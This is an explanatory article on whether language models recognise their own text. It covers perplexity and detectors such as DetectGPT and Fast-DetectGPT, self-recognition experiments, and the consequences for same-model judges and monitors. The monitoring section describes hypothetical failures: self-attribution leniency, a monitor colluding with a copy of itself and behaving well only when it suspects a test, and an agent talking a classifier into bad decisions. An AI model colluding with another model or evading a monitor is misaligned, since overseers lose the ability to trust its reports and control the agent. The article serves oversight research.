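# Language models recognizing their own outputs and what that means for monitoring

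## What does it mean for a language model to recognize its own text?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell text it generated from text by other models or people. This ability matters because developers now use language models to grade model output and monitor AI agents, and the model doing the checking is often the one that did the work. If it can recognize its own work, it might treat that work differently.

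"Recognize" is shorthand here for a difference that researchers can measure in a model's answers, behaviour or internal state. It implies nothing about experience or a sense of self. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) warn in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, that words like "understand" and "intend" can suggest a kind of agency that language models do not have, and they too use such words only as shorthand.

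### Scoring a sentence by hand

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin use the example "So long and thanks for", after which their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text by sampling, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the next probabilities are 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your", 0.04 for "our" and 0.02 for "of". A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1 the program uses the probabilities as they are, and at low temperatures it nearly always takes the most likely token.

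The same probabilities can score a text that already exists, whoever wrote it. Suppose the sentence ends "all the fish", and suppose the model gives "fish" a probability of 0.90 (an invented figure, to finish the sentence). The probability of the whole ending is 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.90, or about 0.30. For long texts such products become uselessly small, so researchers add logarithms instead:

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
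|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | −0.82 |
| the | 0.77 | −0.26 |
| fish | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Log-likelihood (sum) | | −1.19 |

The log-likelihood is never above zero, and the closer it comes to zero, the better the model predicted the text. But it also falls as a text gets longer. Perplexity corrects for length:

perplexity = exp(−log-likelihood / number of tokens)

Here the perplexity is exp(1.19 / 3), or about 1.49. Roughly speaking, the model's predictions were as uncertain at each step as a choice among one and a half equally likely tokens. Replacing "the" with the unlikely word "our", while keeping the other two probabilities the same, lowers the log-likelihood to −4.15 and raises the perplexity to about 3.98. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so a different model would give different numbers for the same sentence.

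Entropy measures how uncertain the model is before it sees the next token. The formula is H = −Σ p log p, summed over all candidate tokens. If the four listed words are the only candidates, entropy is 1.21 nats just before "all" and 0.71 nats just after it. The surprise of a single token is −log p, which is 0.82 nats for "all" and 2.53 nats for the less likely "that".

When a model samples its own text at temperature 1, the average surprise of the tokens equals the entropy, by definition. Text from anywhere else is usually more surprising than the entropy would suggest, though very predictable text, such as a nursery rhyme, can be less surprising. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) expresses the gap as relative excess surprise, (S − H) / H, where S is the surprise of the token that came next and H is the entropy. This is −0.32 for "all" and +1.08 for "that". Over many tokens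 of the model's own sampling, surprise and entropy balance out, so a persistent imbalance suggests that the text came from somewhere else.

### Why training might produce the ability

Developers build these models in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across billions of tokens of web pages, books and other text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the right token more likely. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide post-training into three parts. In instruction tuning, the model trains on example instructions and responses. Preference alignment makes responses that people or another model preferred more probable than the ones they rejected. Reinforcement learning trains the model on problems,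 such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

G. and Lindsey point out that pretraining gives a model no reason to recognize its own text. All its input comes from a fixed collection, and its predictions never become its later input, so it gains nothing by modelling their consequences. Post-training changes this. It usually trains only the assistant's side of a conversation, which makes one speaker special, and it may select responses for how well they do a job rather than for how probable they are. An assistant partway through a long answer is also working from its own earlier words, and it might do better if it treated them as the start of something it is going to finish. Self-recognition could therefore be useful to a post-trained model, but this argument doesn't show that it exists.

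### On-policy text, off-policy text and prefills

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's policy is the probabilities it assigns to the next token in each context. On-policy text is text the model generated in the current situation. Text from any other source, such as a web page, a user's message, or another model's answer, is off-policy.

Because that definition refers to "the situation at hand", text that a model once produced can be off-policy in a new situation. G. and Lindsey ask a model to describe haggis and keep the first words of the reply, "Haggis is". They then ask the same model to think of any food and place those words at the start of its answer. The words are off-policy in the new conversation because the model might have been about to choose pizza. Being on-policy is also a matter of degree. Many current models write out a chain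 of reasoning before they answer, and Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, note that an answer is no longer exactly on-policy once someone removes the reasoning that led to it.

The haggis opening is an example of a prefill, which is text that someone inserts into the model's side of a conversation as if the model had written it. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* presented this as a convenient way for developers to skip preambles or push the model into a particular data format. Prefills are useful to researchers because they separate who wrote a text from whose turn it appears in. These normally coincide, so an experiment has to vary them separately to show which one the model is reacting to.

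The technique has become harder to use on some commercial models. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for agent-building software, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models do not accept a conversation that ends in a prefilled reply. Agno works around this by adding a user message at the end. That suggests a researcher can still plant text in an earlier assistant turn and ask about it afterwards, but cannot make these models continue a planted sentence from the middle. The restriction doesn't apply to models with downloadable weights, because researchers run them on their own machines.

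### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a model and a journalist each summarize the same news article. The claim that "the model recognizes its own summary" could mean any of three things.

The weakest meaning is that the summary carries a statistical trace of its author. An engineer runs both summaries through the model and finds a perplexity of 3 for the model's and 9 for the journalist's. That difference is evidence of who wrote each one, and likelihood detectors, which are programs that identify machine-written text, rely on such evidence. But the engineer made the comparison, and the model itself might still grade both summaries 7 out of 10 and discuss them in the same way.

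A stronger claim is that the model responds differently to its own text. For example, it might give its own summary an 8 and a journalist's a 7, while human editors and other models rate the two equally. This is implicit self-recognition, and a model can have it even if it does no better than chance when asked which summary it wrote. Because every text affects what a model does next, the difference has to depend on authorship rather than content. A good experiment therefore has several models each process texts written by all of them, and checks whether each model behaves unusually with its own.

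The third claim, explicit self-recognition, is that the model can report that it wrote the text. This claim is easy to overstate. A model that answers yes for every text will correctly identify all of its own, and a model that finds a summary in the assistant's turn can infer the author from the position alone. A fair test therefore includes texts by other authors and removes the labels. Even a model that passes may not favour its own text. It could identify its summary every time and still grade it as the editors do.

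### Judges and monitors

A judge is a language model that evaluates outputs, either by scoring them one at a time or by choosing the better of two. Developers now largely use judges instead of people for routine evaluation of tasks like translation and conversation, which have no single right answer. Jurafsky and Martin explain that developers need to compare many slightly different versions of a system, and that constant human rating is expensive and tiresome. Using a judge also spares people from reading abusive material. Developers often check a judge's verdicts against those of human experts on a small sample.

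A monitor checks another model's actions for danger or error, and can flag or block them. It usually watches an agent, a language model that acts by calling other programs, for example to run commands or send email. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a widely used monitor. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask its users to approve individual commands. On individual and team plans, a classifier built on a language model now makes these decisions by default, and blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then tries another route or asks the user. The classifier sees the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's commentary, because, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision.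 When Anthropic wrote that description, the classifier ran on the model Sonnet 4.6, so anyone whose agent also ran on Sonnet 4.6 had a same-model monitor, meaning one built from the same model as the agent it watches.

Developers use the same model as agent and monitor for practical reasons. The agent often runs on their most capable model, and a weaker model may not be able to follow what it did. Khullar and colleagues note that making the safety check a follow-up question in the agent's own conversation saves money, because the system can reuse its stored computations for the conversation so far (the KV cache). A follow-up question is also one of the simplest monitors to build.

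A developer can also paste the action into a fresh conversation and ask the same model about it there, where the action no longer looks like the model's own. Researchers vary whether the action looks like the model's own to test for self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

### Measuring a monitor with AUROC

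Most monitors in this research give each action a suspicion score and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of bad actions caught against the share of good actions wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen bad action gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. A perfect monitor scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

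Suppose a monitor scores three dangerous actions 9, 7 and 4, and four harmless ones 5, 4, 3 and 2. That makes twelve pairs of one dangerous and one harmless action. The 9 and the 7 are each higher than all four harmless scores, while the 4 is higher than two, equal to one and lower than one. Counting the tie as half, the total is 10.5 out of 12, an AUROC of 0.875.

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the actions, which matters when a monitor might be too lenient toward the agent. If every score drops by 2 points, the AUROC stays at 0.875, but a system that raises the alarm at 6 now catches one dangerous action instead of two. If only the dangerous actions' scores drop by 2 points, the AUROC falls to 0.67. A monitor that has become more lenient toward all actions can therefore keep the same AUROC while missing more dangerous ones in use.

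### How a same-model monitor can fail

Suppose a coding agent uploads a company's customer list to a public website, and a monitor running on the same model rates the upload 2 out of 10 for risk.

One explanation is that the monitor is unintentionally lenient. It would have given the upload an 8 in a fresh conversation, but gives it a 2 because the upload appears in its own earlier turn. Khullar and colleagues compare this to the human habit of viewing past decisions more favourably than the alternatives, and think it is unlikely to have the same cause as strategic behaviour.

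In collusion, by contrast, the monitor detects the leak, infers that a copy of itself is responsible, and reports a low risk to help that copy. The monitor needs some ability to recognize the agent, or at least to guess well, and a goal that the cover-up would serve. Such a monitor might also behave perfectly whenever it inferred that it was being tested.

Or the two models may share a blind spot. Perhaps the file had an unremarkable name, and neither the agent nor the monitor connected it with private data. The monitor would then have given the upload a 2 no matter who had made it. This failure comes from gaps in the training both copies share, not from self-recognition, so hiding the author's identity would not prevent it.

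The score is 2 in every case. Showing the monitor the same upload as a stranger's work would help expose a blind spot, because the score would not change. This test would not distinguish leniency from collusion, since either could disappear once the upload no longer looked like the work of a copy of the monitor. To tell those two apart, an investigator needs evidence from the monitor's written reasoning or internal state about whether it had detected the danger before it reported a 2.

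## How do a model's probabilities reveal which text it wrote?

Most of the evidence that language models leave a statistical trace in the text they write comes from attempts to detect machine-written essays and fake news. Many detectors use the probabilities that a language model assigns to a text. Researchers call a detector zero-shot if it was not trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing.

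### A threshold on log-likelihood

The simplest zero-shot detector divides a text's log-likelihood by its number of tokens and classifies the text as machine-written if the average is above some threshold. This works to a degree because models mostly choose likely words. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this method in *DetectGPT* on five open models, using each to distinguish its own output from human writing. The average AUROC was 0.83 for news articles, 0.82 for Wikipedia paragraphs and 0.95 for short stories. Larger models' output was harder to detect. On Wikipedia paragraphs, AUROC fell from 0.91 for GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), to 0.71 for GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion.

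The average also depends on the subject and style of a text. In an invented example, a librarian's notice about holiday opening hours averages −1.9 per token, and a model's odd short story averages −2.6. A threshold of −2.2 gets both texts wrong, and no other threshold gets both right, because the human text is more predictable. People who write in plain, common words are especially likely to be falsely accused. *NormDetect* (2026), which presents a detector for machine-written web pages, notes that existing detectors flag human writing unevenly, and gives non-native speakers as an example.

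### DetectGPT compares a text with its own rewrites

A fairer test would compare the text with other texts on the same subject and in the same style. Mitchell and colleagues get these by making small changes to the text itself. Their detector, DetectGPT, works in three steps:

1. **Perturb.** The program blanks out random two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone. T5, a separate model that fills in blanks, supplies replacements. The program repeats this to produce about 100 slightly different versions.
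2. **Score.** The suspected author computes the log-likelihood of the original and of every version.
3. **Compare.** The program subtracts the average score of the versions from the score of the original.

In symbols, with x for the original and x̃ for a rewrite:

d(x) = log p(x) − mean of log p(x̃)

Dividing d by the standard deviation of the rewrites' scores makes results easier to compare across texts, and typically adds about 0.02 to the AUROC. Here is an invented example with three texts of the same length:

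| Text | Original | Average rewrite | d | Spread | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | −210 | −225 | 15 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Written by a person | −260 | −261 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Written by a person in plain prose | −200 | −201 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

A log-likelihood threshold would rank the plain human text as the most machine-like of the three. DetectGPT gives it the same low score as the other human text, because rewriting it barely changes its likelihood.

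### Why a model's text sits near a local peak

A one-word example shows why rewriting lowers the log-probability of the model's text. Suppose the only candidates for the word after "So long and thanks for" are "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) and "that" (0.08). If the model samples from these probabilities, it picks the likely words more often, and the log-probability of its choice averages −1.21. If a blank-filling program then replaces that word, choosing each of the four equally often, the average falls to −1.59. Each replacement lowers the total log-probability by about 0.38 on average, so forty would lower it by about 15, which is the gap in the table.

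If a person wrote the original and was also equally likely to use any of the four words, the average would be −1.59 both before and after the replacement. Real people and real blank-fillers don't choose uniformly, and changing one word affects the probabilities of later ones, but the same principle applies. A person's word choices don't come from this model's probabilities, so an alternative wording is about as likely to raise the score as to lower it.

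The peak is only a local one. The model's text is rarely the most probable text of its length, and it merely tends to score higher than close paraphrases of itself. Mitchell and colleagues connect d with the curvature of the log-probability function. If f is that function and z is a small random step in a space of meanings, then

f(x) − mean of f(x + z) ≈ −½ tr(H)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at x, and its trace, tr(H), adds up the curvature in every direction. On top of a hill the ground curves downward all around, so the trace is negative and d is positive. This is an interpretation more than a proof, since text is made of separate tokens and has no smooth surface to differentiate. It does explain why the rewrites have to be sensible. Random words would lower the score of any text, whoever wrote it, and DetectGPT performed poorly when Mitchell and colleagues filled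 the blanks at random. It performed better with larger versions of T5.

With sensible rewrites, the average AUROC over the same five models was 0.97 for news and stories and 0.92 for Wikipedia paragraphs. For news written by GPT-NeoX, the AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method. Mitchell and colleagues note that a model that favours one phrasing over equally good alternatives has in effect watermarked its own text, although nobody added a watermark.

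### Fast-DetectGPT needs only one pass

Scoring 100 rewrites of every text is expensive. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, avoid the rewrites by looking at the alternatives for each token separately. At each position they keep the preceding words as they are and ask what log-probability a freshly drawn token would have had. Their score is

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

where μ is the expected log-likelihood of the fresh tokens, added up over all positions, and σ is the standard deviation of that total. A language model computes probabilities for every candidate token anyway when it reads a text, so a single pass supplies all the numbers.

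After "So long and thanks for", the expected log-probability is −1.21 and the standard deviation is 0.53. The word "all" has a log-probability of −0.82, which is 0.39 above expectation, while "that" is 1.31 below it. A single word is weak evidence, but small differences add up. Over 100 tokens with the same spread, an average advantage of 0.16 per token gives a score of 3. This is why longer passages are generally easier to classify.

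Bao and colleagues ran both detectors on news from the same five models. DetectGPT took about 22 hours and Fast-DetectGPT took about 4 minutes, a speedup of 340 times. Fast-DetectGPT was also more accurate. When the model that wrote the text also scored it, the average AUROC across news, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories was 0.989, compared with 0.955 for DetectGPT. When smaller open models scored stories by ChatGPT, Fast-DetectGPT detected 87% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the human-written ones.

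When one model supplies all the probabilities, −μ is the total entropy, so the numerator is entropy minus surprise. If a model samples text at temperature 1 and then scores that text itself, surprise equals entropy on average, so the average score should be zero. Yet Bao and colleagues report typical scores of about 3 for machine text and about 0 for human text. A typical score of 3 must mean either that the text contains likelier tokens than unrestricted sampling would produce, or that a different model supplied the expected values.

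Many programs make models choose likelier tokens by lowering the temperature or excluding the least likely candidates. At a temperature of 0.8, Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC rose to 0.9995. Bao and colleagues suspect that post-training has a similar effect, because they found ChatGPT's text much easier to detect than text from GPT-3, an earlier model without the same post-training. So the detector is partly detecting text that is too predictable in general, which would not identify any particular author.

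### Glimpse fills in hidden probabilities

Fast-DetectGPT needs the probability of every candidate token, which companies selling access to closed models usually don't provide. But some services returned the probability of each token in a submitted text and of the few most likely alternatives. *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses these to estimate the probabilities of the remaining candidates.

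Suppose the text begins "President", and the service reports 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden" and 0.11 for "Donald". The remaining candidates must share 0.28. Glimpse's simplest method assumes that each further probability is a fixed fraction λ of the one before it:

0.11 × (λ + λ² + λ³ + …) = 0.28

This gives λ ≈ 0.72, so the fourth candidate gets 0.079, the fifth 0.057 and so on. Glimpse doesn't need to identify these words, because entropy depends only on the probabilities. Even a crude estimate can help. When Bao and colleagues set the hidden probabilities to zero instead, the average AUROC on their three English datasets fell from 0.963 to 0.931. Two more elaborate ways of estimating the probabilities did about as well overall as the fixed fraction.

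With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, Glimpse reached an average AUROC of 0.954 on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Fast-DetectGPT with small open models reached 0.906 on the same texts.

### Does the true author make the best scorer?

If these scores measured something like self-recognition, a model should spot its own text better than other models do. Mitchell and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, using each model to score text from all three. DetectGPT worked best when the same model wrote and scored the text. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were also better scorers overall than the larger GPT-J.

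Bao and colleagues found the same pattern with more models. Computing the probabilities with a fixed pair of open models, instead of the model that wrote the text, lowered Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC from 0.989 to 0.968. Substituting one model from that pair lowered DetectGPT's from 0.955 to 0.874. The drop was much larger when the substitutes had little in common with the model that wrote the text. For news written by Llama 2, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.935 to 0.697, which Bao and colleagues suspect was due to differences in training data.

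The closed models tested with Glimpse give a less tidy picture. In this table ChatGPT is a version of GPT-3.5, and Babbage is a small OpenAI model with 1.3 billion parameters:

| Scorer | ChatGPT text | GPT-4 text | Claude 3 Opus text | Gemini 1.5 Pro text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage | 0.976 | 0.897 | 0.970 | 0.808 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.977 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.924 |
| GPT-4 | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.982 | 0.895 |

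GPT-4 was better than the other scoring models at detecting GPT-4's text, as the idea predicts. But it did even better on text by Claude 3 Opus, and Babbage did as well as GPT-3.5 on ChatGPT's text. Bao and colleagues conclude that the latest models can effectively detect their own outputs. These results support that, but the models detected other models' outputs about as well.

A scorer seems to need probabilities close to those of the model that wrote the text, but another model can supply them. *kNNProxy* (2026) adjusts a stand-in model's probabilities to resemble those of the suspected author, then uses them in Binoculars, a detector that divides a text's perplexity by a similar measure computed across two related models. The adjustment raised the average AUROC from 0.974 to 0.990.

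### Telling one model from another

All the figures so far come from separating machine text from human text. The harder and more relevant test for self-recognition is whether a score can separate a model's text from another model's, which these figures don't measure. A detector could have an AUROC of 0.99 against human writing and still give every chatbot's text the same score.

*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) tests the harder case of distinguishing one model's text from another's. Four models each continued the openings of news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. A statistical test then used one model's probabilities to classify each continuation as written by that model or by one of the other three. The test worked well for models from different families, and with the larger Qwen model, which has 32 billion parameters, it missed none of the model's own texts. Most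 errors involved models from the same family, which suggests that likelihoods may not reliably distinguish a model from its predecessor. Still, the results show that likelihoods can help identify which model wrote a text, beyond showing that a machine wrote it.

A single curvature score from an unrelated model carries much less information. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) took short texts from five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama) and computed each text's Fast-DetectGPT score with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that had written none of them. They then fitted a simple classifier to that score alone to predict the family. Its accuracy was 44%, compared with 20% for random guessing. Classifiers trained on the full texts exceeded 99%.

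ATLAS uses likelihoods to attribute text to a model family, with a separate scorer for each family. Each scorer is the same Qwen2.5-7B model with a small add-on trained to predict that family's text. For a new text, ATLAS compares the scorers' probabilities token by token. Suppose the Claude scorer gives a token a probability of 0.30, the GPT scorer 0.15 and the Gemini scorer 0.10. Claude scores 1 because its probability is the highest. GPT scores 0.15/0.30, or 0.5, because only Claude's probability is higher. Gemini's probability is lower than both, so it scores (0.10/0.30) × (0.10/0.15), or 0.22. ATLAS softens such scores to different degrees and averages them over the whole text. Since no token can score above 1, a few unusual words can't decide the result.

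ATLAS was 99.7% accurate on the model versions and kinds of writing it had trained on. Its accuracy fell to 84.3% on newer versions from the same families, and to 74.3% when the kind of writing also changed. In that last test, ATLAS attributed more than half of the Gemini texts to Claude. A model's statistical fingerprint evidently changes between versions, and a new release can look more like a competitor's model than like its own predecessor.

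Much of what distinguishes one model's text from another's is ordinary word choice and formatting. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) summarizes an earlier experiment in which a trained classifier correctly identified which of five chat systems wrote a text 97.1% of the time. Accuracy was still 88.9% when the words of each text were in random order, so most of the information was in which words the systems used. Formatting marks alone, such as headings and bullet points, gave 73.1% accuracy.

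A model can also inherit another model's fingerprint through distillation, which means training on that model's outputs. Ko and colleagues gave ATLAS text from six models with publicly known teachers, and it attributed between 63% and 94% of each model's texts to the right teacher. It also attributed 85% of the texts by Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, to Claude, although Kimi's developer has not reported distilling Claude. A detector tuned to find Claude's writing might therefore also flag Kimi's, and Claude might mistake Kimi's writing for its own if it relied on these features.

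### How accurate are detectors now?

Fast-DetectGPT, used off the shelf, does badly on text from recent models. Ko and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.66 on text from models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.58 on text from their successors. When the detector is set to wrongly flag no more than 1% of human texts, it catches 17% of the machine texts in the first group. Ko and colleagues also trained detectors on examples, and these had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on both groups.

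Some of that decline probably comes from the choice of scorer. Ko and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, which had already done poorly on the five models in the Glimpse experiments. Its average AUROC there was 0.746, compared with 0.906 for the older and smaller open models that Fast-DetectGPT normally uses. Nobody has shown that the curvature signal would be equally weak if the newest models scored their own text. *FIBER* (2026) still uses the curvature score as its main signal and adds evidence from other detectors.

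The best detectors today are either systems trained on large collections of examples or frontier models that simply read the text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds on about 36,000 documents. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts, and so did Google's Gemini 4 Carbon when given a short prompt and no examples. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the study's authors works for Pangram, but the finding that a general-purpose model matched Pangram's product does not favor the company.

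Older detectors lose much of their accuracy when someone edits the text. Mitchell and colleagues imitated light editing by having T5 replace random five-word spans, and DetectGPT's AUROC stayed above 0.8 until nearly a quarter of the text had changed. Full paraphrasing did more damage. When Bao and colleagues used a program to reword every sentence of ChatGPT's passages, DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.55, barely better than guessing, and Fast-DetectGPT's fell from 0.96 to 0.87. Swapping two neighbouring words in each long sentence lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC about as much. Bao and colleagues suspect that paraphrasing works mainly by making the text less coherent, so that it no longer resembles either normal human writing or normal machine writing.

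Mixed authorship is still difficult for the newest systems. Desai and colleagues included texts in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose. On a smaller sample, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, labelled the prose of these texts correctly 81% of the time, compared with 96.5% for fully machine-written texts. Some of the errors are disagreements about definitions. In one dataset, the lightest edits changed a median of only 2% of the words, and many readers would still call a text edited that lightly human.

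Frontier models can also name the developer whose model wrote a text, within limits. Desai and colleagues asked five of them to identify the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of those from eight other developers. It identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by recent models (those released in 2026). It attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3 to Claude, which fits ATLAS's results for the earlier Kimi model.

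### Would a model have access to this signal?

In the likelihood experiments, a researcher's program does the calculation outside the model, for example by comparing the perplexities of two summaries. When the model reads a text in an ordinary conversation, its input contains the words but not the probabilities it gave them.

DetectGPT and its successors show that a model's probabilities carry a signal of authorship, sometimes specific enough to pick out one model among several, but they don't show that any model uses it. Desai and colleagues show that models can respond to authorship in another way, by using cues such as vocabulary, punctuation and tone. But a model can learn those cues from examples of anyone's writing, so a model other than Claude could learn to identify Claude's style.

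## Can models say which text is theirs when asked?

Between 2024 and 2026, several research groups tested whether models recognize their own text by asking them. Some groups reported that models identify their own text well above chance, while others found almost no sign of the ability. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the groups asked the question and scored the replies.

### Early tests with news summaries

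In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. They standardized punctuation and initial capitals so that these wouldn't reveal the author. In the pairwise test, they showed a model two summaries of the same article and asked which one it had written. In the individual test, they showed it one summary and asked for a yes or no answer on whether it had written it.

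GPT-4 did best, with an accuracy of 73.5% at distinguishing its summaries from those of the other two models and people. In pairs, all three models found human summaries the easiest to tell from their own. Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of the two stronger models, and GPT-3.5 struggled against GPT-4. Llama 2 was barely reading the texts at all. Panickssery and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, and Llama 2 reversed its choice 89% of the time when the order changed, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 and 25% for GPT-4. (These rates also include questions about which summary was better.)

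In the individual test, the models differed mainly in how willing they were to say yes. This table gives the average probability each model put on "yes":

| Model asked | Llama 2's summaries | GPT-3.5's summaries | GPT-4's summaries | Human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.725 | 0.730 | 0.715 | 0.726 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.860 | 0.878 | 0.885 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4 | 0.195 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.013 |

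Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 leaned toward claiming everything, and GPT-4 toward claiming nothing. Panickssery and colleagues compared these probabilities article by article and concluded that only GPT-4 could tell authors apart in this format. The averages clearly support this only for human summaries. GPT-4 was three times as inclined to claim its own summaries as human ones, but it was five times as inclined to claim Llama 2's as its own. (After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90% in telling their summaries from others, so the skill is easy to teach.)

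Laine and colleagues included a similar task in their Situational Awareness Dataset (2024), which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. According to St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, each model was given a text of its own and one by a person, and had to pick out its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results as mixed, with some models clearly above chance. But because the other text was always by a person, the task doesn't test whether a model can tell its text from another model's.

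### Choosing the best answer instead

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) adapted the security questions that banks use to identify customers. The researchers asked ten models, including GPT-4, three Claude 3 models and two Llama 3 models, to write questions whose answers would help them recognize themselves. All ten then answered the questions without being told their purpose. After removing answers that mentioned a model or developer by name, the researchers showed each model two, three or five answers and asked it to pick its own.

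Many of the questions called for an arbitrary choice, such as inventing an entity with three unusual powers. Others tested a skill, such as counting how often the letter "e" occurs in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". The ten models' answers to that question ranged from three (the correct count) to eight.

Claude 3 Opus, asked to pick out its own answer from a pair, chose its own over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time. GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. A model that was guessing would be right half the time, so GPT-3.5's score suggests that it could tell the answers apart but systematically claimed the wrong one. Most of the other models showed the same pattern. Each model tended to pick answers by models that do well on public benchmarks.

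Davidson and colleagues suspected that the models were picking the best answer. When the researchers asked which answer the models preferred, instead of which one they had written, the choices followed much the same pattern. The researchers also showed the models answers to two unrelated questions, with the questions hidden, which makes quality harder to compare. For many models, accuracy then moved toward 50%.

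Comparing choices among two answers with choices among five takes some mathematics. Davidson and colleagues assumed that a model gives every answer a random score and picks the highest. Scores for other models' answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for its own answer have mean X instead. With two answers, the chance of picking its own is

P = Φ(X / √2)

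where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If X is 0.43, the model is right 62% of the time with two answers and about 31% of the time with five, so those two results indicate the same ability. After this conversion, many of the models had similar scores whether they chose among two, three or five answers.

Some of the successes came from habits of phrasing. Llama 3 70B often opened with a compliment or an expression of enthusiasm, and Claude 3 Opus often began by half-refusing before it answered anyway. This table shows how often the two models picked their own answers, when answers had a limit of 100 words:

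| Model | Plain answers | Answers with a preamble | Answers with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 62% | 82% | 75% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67% | 80% | 88% |

A habitual opening is a real clue to authorship, so using it counts as a kind of recognition. This recognition is fragile, because anyone could remove the clue by deleting the first sentence. Both models also beat chance on plain answers, but they were among the stronger models in the test, so a preference for good answers could explain that result too.

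### Ten newer models and a 90% baseline

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, on subjects such as renewable energy and remote work, which made a set of 1,000 texts at each length. Every model then answered the question "Did you generate this text?" for each text in both sets.

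Only a tenth of the texts in each set were the model's own, so a model that always answered "no" would score 90%. The models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. In a second task, they chose the author from a list of all ten models and were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. For the long texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. Bai and colleagues concluded that the models consistently fail at self-recognition.

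A model can score below 90% and still have some ability to recognize its own text. Suppose it wrote 100 of 1,000 texts, and it says yes to 70% of its own and 20% of the rest. It is then right about 70 of its own texts and 720 of the other 900, so its accuracy is 79%. Always saying no would score 90%, but the model is still three and a half times as likely to claim a text it wrote as one it didn't.

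More generally, let t be the share of its own texts that a model claims, and f the share of other texts that it claims. Then

accuracy = 0.1t + 0.9(1 − f)

and this is above 0.9 only if t is more than nine times f. Very few useful tests are that sharp. If the model in the example knew that only one text in ten was its own, and wanted the highest accuracy, it ought to say no every time. Even when it is inclined to say yes, the chance that the text is its own is just 70 out of 250, or 28%.

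Balanced accuracy avoids the problem by giving the model's own texts and other texts equal weight. It is the average of t and 1 − f, and any model that ignores the text scores 50%, however often it says yes. Bai and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's claims that are correct) with recall (the share of its own texts that it claims):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

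Here is how four imaginary models would score if a tenth of the texts were their own:

| Yes to own texts | Yes to other texts | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| 70% | 20% | 79% | 75% | 40% |
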